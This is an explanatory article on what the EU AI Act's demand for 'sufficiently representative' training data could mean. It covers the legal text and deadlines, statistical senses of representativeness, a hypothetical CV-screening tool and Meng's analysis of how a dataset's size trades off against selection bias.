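# What a legal demand for representative training data can mean in practice

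## What does the law ask of training data?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, banning a few practices and setting requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 10 requires companies that train high-risk systems to use datasets that are, among other things, "sufficiently representative". The Act does not define this phrase. Statisticians use "representative" in several senses, and a dataset can be representative in one sense but not in another.

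### Datasets, populations and distributions

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from examples. To build a program that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, a developer collects records of past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit the labels. These records are the training data. The developer keeps other records back for validation and testing. The developer uses the validation data to choose between versions of the model and to set whatever training does not set, such as how long to train, and then measures the error rate on the test data, which the model has not learned from, to estimate how it will do with new borrowers. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, follow the same division.

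In statistics, a population is all the people or cases that someone wants to know about, and a sample is the part of it that they have data on. An AI system's target population is the people or cases its maker intends it for. For the loan program, that means everyone who will apply to the lender while the program is in use. Most of them have not applied yet, so nobody can list them. Training data are a sample only in a loose sense, because nobody drew them at random from the target population. The lender used the records it had on file, and it has repayment records only for applicants it accepted.

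A distribution describes how often each value, or combination of values, occurs. Suppose two datasets of 1,000 borrowers each include 500 women and 200 self-employed people. In the first, all the self-employed borrowers are men; in the second, half are women. Checking sex and employment separately would show no difference between the datasets, but only the second has any information about self-employed women. Saying that a dataset resembles a population therefore means little without specifying which variables, and which combinations of them, are being compared.

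### The wording of Article 10

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 1, if developing a high-risk system involves training a model with data, the training, validation and testing sets must meet the criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4. The paragraph also refers to a new Article 4a, on the use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The amendment did not change paragraphs 2 to 4, which legislators wrote in 2024.

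Paragraph 2 is about the provider's conduct. It lists eight matters that data governance must cover, including design choices, the origin of the data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. Two bear directly on representativeness. The provider must formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and it must identify gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A careful company can do all this and document it. Paragraphs 3 and 4 are more demanding because they concern the datasets themselves, however much care the provider took.

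Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and contain no errors, "to the best extent possible". "To the best extent possible" requires providers only to do their best to make the data error-free and complete. It does not obviously apply to "representative", which is qualified only by "sufficiently". If it does not, a provider who tried hard would comply despite missing some errors, but not if the dataset were still unrepresentative. No court has ruled on this reading because the requirement does not apply yet.

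The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter. Its Article 10(3) required datasets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, without "sufficiently" and without any reference to the system's purpose. ("Sufficiently" did appear in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law.) Nobody could have complied to the letter, since large datasets always contain errors. Amendments that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 14 June 2023 put "sufficiently" into the article itself, and the final Act kept it. This made the requirement easier to meet but harder to apply, because representativeness became a matter of degree and Article 10 does not set a threshold. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article, which has no legal force, still omits the word and reads much like the 2021 text.

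"Relevant" is the least troublesome of the adjectives. It excludes data with no bearing on the task. For example, mortgage records from the 1980s may reveal little about who repays a credit card today. The word does not require the data to contain different kinds of cases in any particular proportions.

The next sentence of paragraph 3 requires "appropriate statistical properties", including, "where applicable", with regard to the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This could explain "sufficiently representative", in which case a dataset is representative when its statistics suit the affected groups. It could also be a separate requirement. The text supports either reading, and it doesn't specify the properties or the groups. *Recital 67* makes clear that the adjectives cover the labels as well. A loan dataset with the right mix of borrowers may still fall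 short if every label reflects one bank's unusual definition of default.

These requirements all depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider largely sets. Article 3 defines the term as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. Digital Policy Alert's copy of the 2021 proposal has the same definition. A provider can shrink its target population by declaring a narrower purpose, for instance by restricting a diagnostic tool to adults. But sales material counts too, so a company that advertises a product to lenders across Europe can hardly claim that its purpose is limited to Belgium.

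Paragraph 4 adds that datasets must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A geographical difference might be that two countries record income differently, and a behavioural one that borrowers have begun to write their applications with a chatbot, which older records would not show. Paragraph 4 is easier to satisfy than paragraph 3 because, under Article 42(1), authorities must presume that a system meets it if the provider has trained and tested the system on data "reflecting" the setting. The Act does not define "reflecting" either.

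The last sentence of paragraph 3 allows datasets to have the required characteristics either individually or in combination. A provider can therefore join a dataset of French borrowers to one of Italian borrowers, even if neither would be enough alone. It is less clear which kinds of combination count. Read literally, the sentence might let a test set with many older borrowers make up for a training set with few. That would be strange, because a model doesn't learn from its test data.

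### Which systems, whose duty, and from when

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to a system that is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Many medical devices meet these conditions. The second applies to systems with a use listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the areas in that list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A provider may conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment,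 and this exemption is never available for systems that profile individuals.

The provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must meet Article 10. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The bank is not responsible for the training data, but Article 26 requires it to ensure that the data it feeds into the system are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. Providers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

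None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the EU postponed them in a law widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 in its title, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the date the institutions adopted the law. That cannot be right, because the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the text only on 16 June.

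Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. It may not apply to some of these products, because the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this affects. Machinery is no longer directly covered, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law.

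A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's recitals, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could release a system in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without having to show that its data were representative. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

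### Standards and missing guidelines

EU product law commonly states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that one of the recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but there is a strong incentive to do so. The European Commission explains that once the Official Journal has published the reference to such a standard, a system that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The burden of proof then falls on any public authority that thinks the system is unlawful.

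The phrase "sufficiently representative" is open to interpretation, so if a standard on data contained a test for representativeness, most companies would in practice take the phrase to mean passing that test. An authority could still argue that a dataset which passed was unrepresentative, but it would have to make the case itself.

No such standard is in force. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on the high-risk requirements, including the governance and quality of datasets, due by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, one standard had been published by October 2026, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The others, including the drafts on data and bias, were still in preparation.

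Official guidance has not filled the gap. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, and a notice from the Commission's AI Office, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, promised them during 2026. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only this classification and that guidance on compliance would follow. There was no sign of that guidance by early December 2026, so a provider now assembling a dataset for a product it will launch in 2028 has little to rely on beyond the text of the Act.

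### The same demand on medical devices

Regulators outside the EU also ask for representative data. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator, the MHRA, jointly issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that clinical study participants and datasets should be "representative of the intended patient population". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, included a version of this principle in its own guidance in January 2025. The principles are not binding law, but they are more specific than Article 10 in some ways. The 2021 document identifies the population as the intended patients, gives examples of the characteristics that matter (age, gender, sex, race and ethnicity) and calls for a sample of adequate size,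 so that results generalise reasonably to those patients. It gives no figure for an adequate size, and leaves the manufacturer to decide how closely the data must match the patient population.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications for employers in Germany, Poland and Portugal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and the tool cannot use the exemption for low-risk cases because it profiles individual applicants. The company is the provider, and the employers are deployers. The company trained the tool on 300,000 past applications, each labelled to show whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. Of these, 210,000 came from employers in Germany, 60,000 from Poland and 30,000 from Portugal, but the company expects about equal use in the three countries.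 Are its data sufficiently representative?

What the law asks of training data depends first on whom the data should represent. The company might compare its data with the people who apply to its present customers, with everyone who will apply through the tool after launch, or with the whole workforce of the three countries. These populations differ because, for example, someone who has held the same job for thirty years belongs to the workforce but may never appear among the applicants. Article 10(3) points towards the people on whom the provider intends the tool to be used. This favours future applicants, but the company knows least about them.

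Representativeness also depends on which characteristics are compared. Country, language and occupation are obvious choices. Age, sex, disability and ethnic origin matter for discrimination law, but CVs often do not record them. Even if the applicants in the dataset resembled future applicants in every recorded way, most of the interview decisions used as labels would still be those of German recruiters, and the tool would learn their preferences.

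The word "sufficiently" leaves the company to decide how closely its data must resemble the expected use. Portugal accounts for a tenth of the data and a third of the expected use, and Article 10 does not rank the options for dealing with this gap. The company could cut the German and Polish records to 30,000 each, which would give the three countries equal shares but discard 210,000 applications. It could keep everything and argue that 30,000 Portuguese applications are enough for the tool to learn from. Or it could buy another Portuguese dataset, as the rule on combinations allows, though that dataset might come mostly from hotels and restaurants.

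The Act is clearer about who receives the evidence than about what would count as proof. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives national authorities, and any independent assessor involved, the information to check it. Providers of recruitment tools, however, can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Unless an authority asks, the provider may be the only party that examines the 300,000 applications. Employers receive instructions for use, with information about the training data where appropriate. An applicant in Porto who suspects that the tool learned mainly from German hiring decisions has no right under Article 10 to see the data.

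## What does "representative" mean in statistics?

Statisticians argued about representative samples long before the EU legislated on them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the debate to 1895, when Anders Kiær, director of Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could learn about a whole population by studying part of it. Official statisticians at the time aimed to count everybody, and one critic objected that calculation could not replace the observation of facts.

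Kiær compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a very large one with the same contents. He had two procedures for choosing a sample. One picked people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences could affect the choice. The other used census figures to give each county and industry its share of the sample. Both procedures seem reasonable, but they can produce different samples. A sample picked by surname may contain too few fishermen by chance, and a sample with the right number of fishermen may include only those who live closest to the road.

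### Six uses of one phrase

In 1979 the American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began publishing a series of papers on what scientists and other writers meant by "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from the first two papers:

- Bare assertion: a writer calls data representative to make them sound trustworthy, and gives no reason.
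- Absence of selective forces: nothing about people, such as their income or their willingness to talk to strangers, made them more or less likely to end up in the sample.
- Miniature: the sample has the same proportions as the population. If a fifth of all borrowers are self-employed, so are a fifth of the borrowers in the sample.
- Typical case: one case stands for a whole group, as when a journalist reports on an "average" town.
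- Coverage: the sample includes every kind of case, in whatever proportions.
- Pointer to a stated sampling method: the word itself means little, and the writer goes on to explain how the sample came about.

Kruskal and Mosteller preferred to use the phrase to point to an explanation, provided that the explanation followed. The list is not exhaustive. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, count nine interpretations across Kruskal and Mosteller's three 1979 papers. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard added two categories for machine learning: synthetic data that developers generate to imitate real data, and datasets whose makers do not mention representativeness.

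### Random selection

The usual way to keep selective forces out of a sample is random selection, in which a case's chance of entering the dataset does not depend on the quantity under study. In a survey of incomes, for example, people with big houses must be no more likely to enter the sample than people with small ones, because house size is correlated with income. The simplest design gives everybody the same chance. Unequal chances are also acceptable if the researcher knows them, since the analysis can then give less weight to people who were more likely to enter.

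The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave this approach a firm basis in 1934. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020), he applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. A method was representative if it let the researcher state a range for the unknown quantity that would be wrong no more often than a rate fixed in advance, whatever the population looked like. The justification lies entirely in the procedure, so nobody has to inspect the people it selected.

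A random sample can fail to be a miniature of the population, just as ten flips of a fair coin need not give exactly five heads. Zhao's example is the National Comorbidity Survey, a large US study of mental illness. Its designers came as close to random sampling as they could, yet 47.5% of their core sample were men, against 49.1% of the population. They corrected this by giving more weight to the men's answers, a technique known as post-stratification. They also adjusted for age, marital status, race, education, region and whether people lived in cities. A comparable German survey adjusted for employment status but not for race or education, and an Australian one made no adjustments. Neyman's theory doesn't specify which characteristics to check, because it treats the sampling method as sufficient.

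Researchers can match a sample to the population only on recorded characteristics, but random selection also works, on average, for characteristics that nobody recorded. The statistician Margaret Hogg made this point in the early debates. It matters for training data, which often don't record the characteristics that lawyers care about most.

Schouten and colleagues, who worked at the Dutch national statistics office, turned the absence of selective forces into a number. Suppose each person in a population has some probability ρ of answering a survey if asked, and let S(ρ) be the standard deviation of these probabilities, that is, how much they vary from person to person. Their indicator is

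R = 1 − 2S(ρ)

If everybody is equally likely to answer, S is 0 and R is 1. If half the population would certainly answer and the other half certainly would not, S is 0.5 and R is 0. Nobody can check directly whether everybody is equally likely to answer, because seeing whether a person answered once does not reveal how likely they were to answer. Schouten and colleagues therefore also gave a weaker definition that a statistical office can test, which requires the average probability of answering to be the same in every category of some known characteristic, such as age band or region.

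They applied the estimated indicator to a Dutch household survey from 1998. Interviewers kept going back to people who had not answered, which raised the response rate from 47.2% after one month to 59.7% after two, but R fell with each further attempt. According to registers, 12.1% of the original sample received a social allowance, compared with 10.5% of those who had answered by the end of the first month and 10.4% of those who had answered by the end of the second.

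R would be much less useful for a training dataset that contains only a small fraction of all cases. The standard deviation S cannot exceed √(ρ̄(1 − ρ̄)), where ρ̄ is the average probability of inclusion. If a company holds 1% of all job applications in its market, S is at most about 0.1, so R is at least 0.8 however lopsided its records are.

### Proportional match

Of the six uses, a bare assertion gives researchers nothing to measure, and a pointer depends on the method it points to. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduced the other four to three measurable concepts, which they call reflection, coverage and representatives. A random sample can fall under reflection or coverage, depending on the researcher's purpose.

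"Reflection" means the same thing as "miniature". A dataset is a proportional match if each group's share of it equals the group's share of the target population. For a characteristic with many ordered values, such as age or income, a proportional match means that the dataset and the population have the same distribution, and the natural measure of any mismatch is a distance between the two distributions.

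One such distance is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Let F(x) be the share of the dataset with a value of x or less, and G(x) the same share in the population. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

KS = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

If 60% of the people in a dataset are 35 or younger but only 45% of the population are, the gap at age 35 is 0.15, and KS is at least that large.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the mismatched values are. It is easiest to picture the two distributions as piles of earth of the same total weight. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times how far it travels. In symbols, for distributions P and Q,

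W₁(P, Q) = min over π of Σ d(x, y) π(x, y)

Here π is a plan that states how much earth goes from each x to each y, and d(x, y) is the distance between them. A more general version raises the distances to a power p and takes the p-th root of the total. A dataset has a small Wasserstein distance from its population if its members are all one year too old, and a large one if they are all thirty years too old. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic might barely distinguish these two datasets if everyone in the population is about the same age.

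Comparing averages is easier than comparing whole distributions, but very different distributions can have the same average. A dataset of only 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds can have the same mean age as a population whose ages run from 18 to 65. Statisticians use significance tests to judge whether a given distance between two distributions could have arisen by chance.

The number of characteristics is a harder problem. Kiær's barrel was supposed to match the population in every respect, including all combinations of characteristics, and no sample smaller than the population can do that. Ten characteristics with four values each produce 1,048,576 combinations, so a dataset of 300,000 people must leave most of them empty. Researchers who tried to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, could do so for only one attribute at a time. When they combined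 race with gender, some categories had too few pictures left. A claim that a dataset matches the population proportionally can therefore apply only to a particular list of characteristics.

### Coverage

Under the strictest version of coverage, a dataset must contain at least one case from every relevant part of the target population, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard liken this to Noah's ark and propose two measures of diversity to assess it.

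For characteristics with separate categories, such as country or race, they use Shannon entropy. If sᵢ is the share of the dataset in category i, then

C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

Entropy is 0 when every case falls in the same category, and highest when all categories have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three categories is about 1.10.

Entropy is an imperfect test of coverage because it also depends on how evenly the data is spread across groups. For example, a dataset of job applications from Germany, Poland and Portugal could be half German and half Polish, with nothing from Portugal, and have an entropy of 0.69. Another could be 98% German, 1% Polish and 1% Portuguese, and have an entropy of 0.11. Only the second includes all three countries, yet its entropy is much lower. A regulator checking for missing groups would do better to count the empty categories.

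The other measure, geometric diversity, suits data that consist of many numbers per case, such as images. Each case is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each feature. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction span a thin parallelogram with a small area, and two at right angles span a large one. With more cases, the area becomes a volume:

G = √det(DᵀD)

Here D is the table of data with one column per case, and det is the determinant, which gives the squared volume. A dataset of near-duplicates has a volume close to zero. The volume is exactly zero whenever there are more cases than features, as in most tables about people, so Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard had to compute a related quantity for their own experiment. Volumes are only comparable between samples of the same size. They can be used to tell whether one sample is more varied than another, but not how much of the population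 either covers.

### Typical cases

A typical case is an individual, real or constructed, that stands for a group. It might be the group's average member or its most common type. How well it does this depends on how much the members differ, and the measure is the spread within the group, for instance the variance:

V = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Here n is the size of the group, xᵢ is the value for each member and m is the value for the typical case. If all the nurses who apply to a hospital have between 8 and 12 years' experience, a nurse with 10 years represents them well. If half have just qualified and half have worked for 20 years, the average is still 10, but the variance is 100 and no applicant is close to the average.

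In machine learning, some algorithms pick a small "representative set" out of a large dataset by removing near-duplicates. Chasalow and Levy point out that such a set represents the dataset it came from, which may itself represent the outside world poorly.

### What dataset makers mean by the word

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced new datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, to find out which of these meanings researchers use. They recorded every sense in which each paper described its data as representative or unrepresentative, so one paper could count under several meanings.

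Coverage was the most common sense, appearing in 66 of the 108 papers (61%). Selective forces came up in 41 (38%), mostly because authors were acknowledging that their data were skewed. One team, for instance, explained that its volunteers were mainly students at its own university. Only 15 papers (14%) used the miniature sense, and 14 (13%) the typical one. Ten papers (9%) asserted without support that their data were representative. One of them called a set of questions about dates and times, drawn from Wikipedia, "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". All 108 papers described how the data were collected. Among 32 dataset papers from ICCV, a computer vision conference, 84% used the coverage sense and 31% the miniature sense.

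These figures reflect authors' claims, which the data may not have met. The conference probably influenced those claims, because it recommended a documentation template that includes a question about whether a sample is representative, with geographic coverage as the example. Even so, dataset builders evidently don't think first of matching proportions.

Safety engineers in a working group from the aircraft, rail and car industries define a representative sample as one that contains the population's key characteristics in similar proportions (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*). They add that nobody can demonstrate this if the population's distribution is unknown. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, read the Commission's draft of the AI Act in much the same way. They take a representative dataset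 to be one with the same mean, standard deviation and other summary figures as the population, and they judged the draft's data criteria unrealistic partly for that reason. If an AI provider holds the dataset makers' view and the authority inspecting it holds the engineers' view, they may disagree about whether a dataset is representative without either having made a mistake.

### An experiment with Californian incomes

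Proportional match and coverage can also lead to different models. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard showed this with US census survey data on 195,665 working Californians. They trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine characteristics, including age, education, hours worked, sex and race. In each of five rounds they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the remaining 156,532.

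They drew the samples in three ways. For the miniature, they divided people into 54 groups by age, sex and race and took the same fraction of each group at random. For the density-based sample, they measured how far each person was from the most similar others in the data and gave isolated people a higher chance of selection. For the third, they used a determinantal point process, which gives sets of people with greater geometric diversity a higher chance of selection.

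The table shows the results, with a model trained on all 156,532 people for comparison. Error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual log income. Disparity is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the predictions for White Californians (62.2% of the data) and those for Native Americans (0.9%). A disparity of 0 would mean that the predictions had the same distribution for both groups. The last column is the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population in hours worked, which the miniature was not designed to match.

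| Training data | Error | Disparity | Entropy of race | Distance in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.7912 | 0.2286 | – | – |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 1.184 | 0.066 |
| Density-based | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 1.820 | 3.709 |
| Determinantal | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 1.939 | 1.151 |

The miniature had a fifth as many people as the full data but was almost exactly as accurate. It stayed very close to the population in hours worked, much as Kiær would have hoped, but it had the largest disparity of the three samples. Only about 280 of its 31,306 members can have been Native American.

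The density-based sample cut the disparity by about a third, but its error was 5% higher because it replaced many ordinary cases with unusual ones. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the models outside California, to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density-based model outperformed the one trained on the miniature in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. They found the same pattern when they trained on Massachusetts.

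The determinantal sample fell in between, with an error about 1% above the miniature's and a disparity about 11% lower. It was the most diverse sample by both entropy and geometric diversity, but the density-based sample reduced the disparity more. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that either method can fail to help a minority whose members look much like everybody else in the recorded data.

The experiment is limited as evidence about training data in general. A linear regression on nine variables needs few examples, which helps explain why throwing away four fifths of the data barely hurt the miniature's performance. The model was also not very accurate, since an error of 0.79 on this scale means that a typical prediction was off by a factor of more than two. The most important limit is that the disparity measures whether the model predicts similar incomes for two groups, not whether it predicts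 each group's incomes correctly.

### Group adequacy

A company that wants to know whether its tool will work for Native Americans, or for Portuguese applicants, needs a meaning of "representative" that none of the composition measures captures. A dataset has group adequacy if it holds enough data for the trained model's error on each group to fall below a stated level. If err(g) is the error on group g and τ is the highest acceptable error, the condition is

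err(g) ≤ τ for every group g

Group adequacy concerns results, so it depends on more than the dataset. The same 30,000 Portuguese applications might be plenty for a simple model but too few for a complicated one. If Portuguese recruiters base their decisions on something that CVs do not contain, the applications might be inadequate for any model, and collecting more of them would not help. How the error depends on allocation, the fraction of the data that comes from each group, is a separate mathematical question.

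Chasalow and Levy cite a related use of "representative" by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who study errors in face-analysis software and call a dataset "user-representative" if it has equal numbers from each subgroup of users. Including equal numbers is one way to pursue group adequacy, but it may fail, and it conflicts with proportional match whenever the groups differ in size.

### The political word

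People also associate "representative" with ideas from politics, where the word was in use before statisticians adopted it. Chasalow and Levy identify four sources of tension: likeness, exclusion, authority and aspiration.

A person can represent others by likeness, which means resembling them, but people also choose representatives, such as lawyers and members of parliament, for their ability. From the 1860s the US government estimated harvests with the help of volunteer farmers, whom it valued because they judged crops better than their neighbours did. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials asked farmers to report only on their own farms. The volunteers' unusual skill then became a defect, because their farms were unusual too. Random sampling eventually replaced the volunteers, and ordinary farmers lost their part in producing the figures.

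*Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, is an example of exclusion. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but they chose one with few Black and immigrant residents and left the Black residents out of their results. The town they presented as typical reflected an ideal of America more than the country's actual population.

The word "representative" also lends authority to whoever uses it. In the 1930s, George Gallup promoted his opinion polls as a scientific cross-section of the public and a service to democracy, although much of their value was to businesses and political parties. A company that describes its training data as representative may benefit in the same way, even if nobody has tested the claim.

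Aspiration is the hardest of the four to translate into a statistical test. In the 1880s American life insurers sold Black customers policies that paid two thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium, and justified this with census figures on death rates. Activists replied that figures from the years around slavery could not represent Black Americans' future as free people, and that equal treatment was a right even if the figures were correct. Several northern states passed laws against the practice. The same objection applies to a dataset that exactly matches the proportions in past hiring decisions. If employers rarely invited women to interviews for engineering jobs, the dataset will contain the same pattern.

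### One dataset, several verdicts

These meanings give different answers for the CV-screening company, which has 210,000 applications from Germany, 60,000 from Poland and 30,000 from Portugal, and expects equal use in the three countries. Suppose that no Portuguese application is from a nurse, and that the company accepts an error rate of up to 15% in each country. Suppose also that the tool is wrong about 10% of German, 13% of Polish and 14% of Portuguese applicants when trained on all the data, and that these figures rise to 14%, 15% and 17% when the company cuts the data to 30,000 applications per country. The error rate for Portugal could rise even though its data stay the same, because the tool has fewer German and Polish CVs from which to learn what CVs have in common.

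| Test | All 300,000 applications | 30,000 from each country |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional match by country | Fails | Passes |
| Coverage of countries | Passes | Passes |
| Coverage of every occupation in every country | Fails | Fails |
| Group adequacy at 15% | Passes | Fails |

For the full dataset to match proportionally, 110,000 of its 300,000 applications (37%) would have to come from a different country. The same applications would match exactly if the company expected 70% of its use in Germany, 20% in Poland and 10% in Portugal, so the result depends on the company's plans as well as its data. Neither dataset is a random sample of the target population, because the company could only use applications that its customers had already received.

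The wording of Article 10 gives some support to most of these meanings. "Representative" alone suggests proportional match. Delseny et al. and Kretschmer et al. read it this way, and dictionaries tend to define a representative sample similarly. Article 42 describes data that match the setting of use as "reflecting" it, which also suggests proportional match. "Sufficiently" could then set a tolerance, such as a maximum distance between the two distributions.

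Coverage fits better with "complete", and with the provider's duty under paragraph 2 to identify gaps in the data. Paragraph 4, on the geographical and other settings of use, also seems to require that each setting appear in the data, and it does not specify shares. Random selection has less support. Paragraph 2 requires providers to consider how they collected the data and where it came from, but no provision requires random selection. Typical cases have the least support, because paragraph 3 refers to the people and groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a company would learn little about groups from a handful of average applicants.

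The case for group adequacy is based on the law's purpose. Paragraph 2 requires an assessment of whether the quantity of data is suitable and a search for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The new Article 4a (Council of the European Union, 2026) even lets a provider process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct those biases. On this reading, data are "sufficiently" representative when there are enough of them for the system to work for everyone it affects.

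Other articles make that reading less certain. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. If Article 10 were only about results, it would largely repeat those requirements. It applies to datasets, and a company could breach it even if its system happened to perform well. But a legislator that cared about performance for specific groups in Article 13 probably also cared about it in Article 10, so group adequacy is probably part of what "sufficiently" means.

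Until a standard or a court settles what "representative" means, a provider has to choose a meaning and write it down. Paragraph 2 already requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that dataset makers name the purpose, the target population, the concept of representativeness they used and the sampling method. A provider could state, for example, that each country's share of the data is within five percentage points of its expected share of use. An authority with access to the records and the sales forecast could check that statement, whereas "our data are representative" would be a bare assertion.

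## Does a larger dataset become more representative?

A provider without a random sample can still point to the size of its dataset. Size helps with some of the meanings above. A larger dataset is more likely to cover every group, and a model usually makes fewer errors on a group when it has more data from it. There is also an exact answer, at least for averages, to whether size makes up for selective forces. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) derives it, starting from a practical question: is a 1% survey with a 60% response rate more trustworthy than a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population?

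### Meng's identity

Suppose a population has N cases and a dataset holds n of them, a fraction f = n/N. Let G be some quantity that every case has, such as an applicant's age, and let R be 1 for cases in the dataset and 0 for the rest. Let E be the average over random picks of one case from the whole population, with every case equally likely.

The dataset's mean is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R. Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into E(RG)/E(R). The population's mean is E(G), so the error of the dataset's mean is

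E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)] / E(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Since R is 1 for a fraction f of the population and 0 for the rest, its average is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G gives

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

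Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dataset with accurate values, however the data were collected. Data quality here means ρ, the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity of interest. Under simple random selection, ρ is tiny, typically about 1/√N. It need not be this small when people or companies decide what to include.

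### What a biased dataset is worth

The CV-screening company can serve as an example. Suppose that employers in its three countries receive 6 million applications a year, that 20% of them lead to an interview, and that the company's 300,000 records are 5% of the total. Suppose too that employers who buy screening software interview more readily than others, so that a successful application has a 7.2% chance of being in the dataset and an unsuccessful one a 4.5% chance. The correlation ρ is then only 0.05. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no quantity with a 20% average is 0.4, so

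error = 0.05 × √(0.95/0.05) × 0.4 ≈ 0.087

The company's data would show an interview rate of about 28.7%, when the true rate is 20%.

To express this as an effective sample size, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have the same average squared error. A random sample of m cases from a large population has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of the identity and cancelling σ² gives

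m ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the company this is 0.0526 × 400, or about 21, so its 300,000 applications give about as much information on the interview rate as 21 random ones. This effective sample size differs from the older one that survey researchers use, which accounts for unequal weights but ignores selection bias (*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, 2026).

If the company doubles its data by signing up more employers of the same kind, both chances of inclusion double, but the interview rate in the data stays at 28.7% and the effective size stays at 21. The conventional margin of error shrinks from about 0.16 percentage points to 0.11, but it is still centered on the wrong rate. The larger dataset therefore makes a wrong estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

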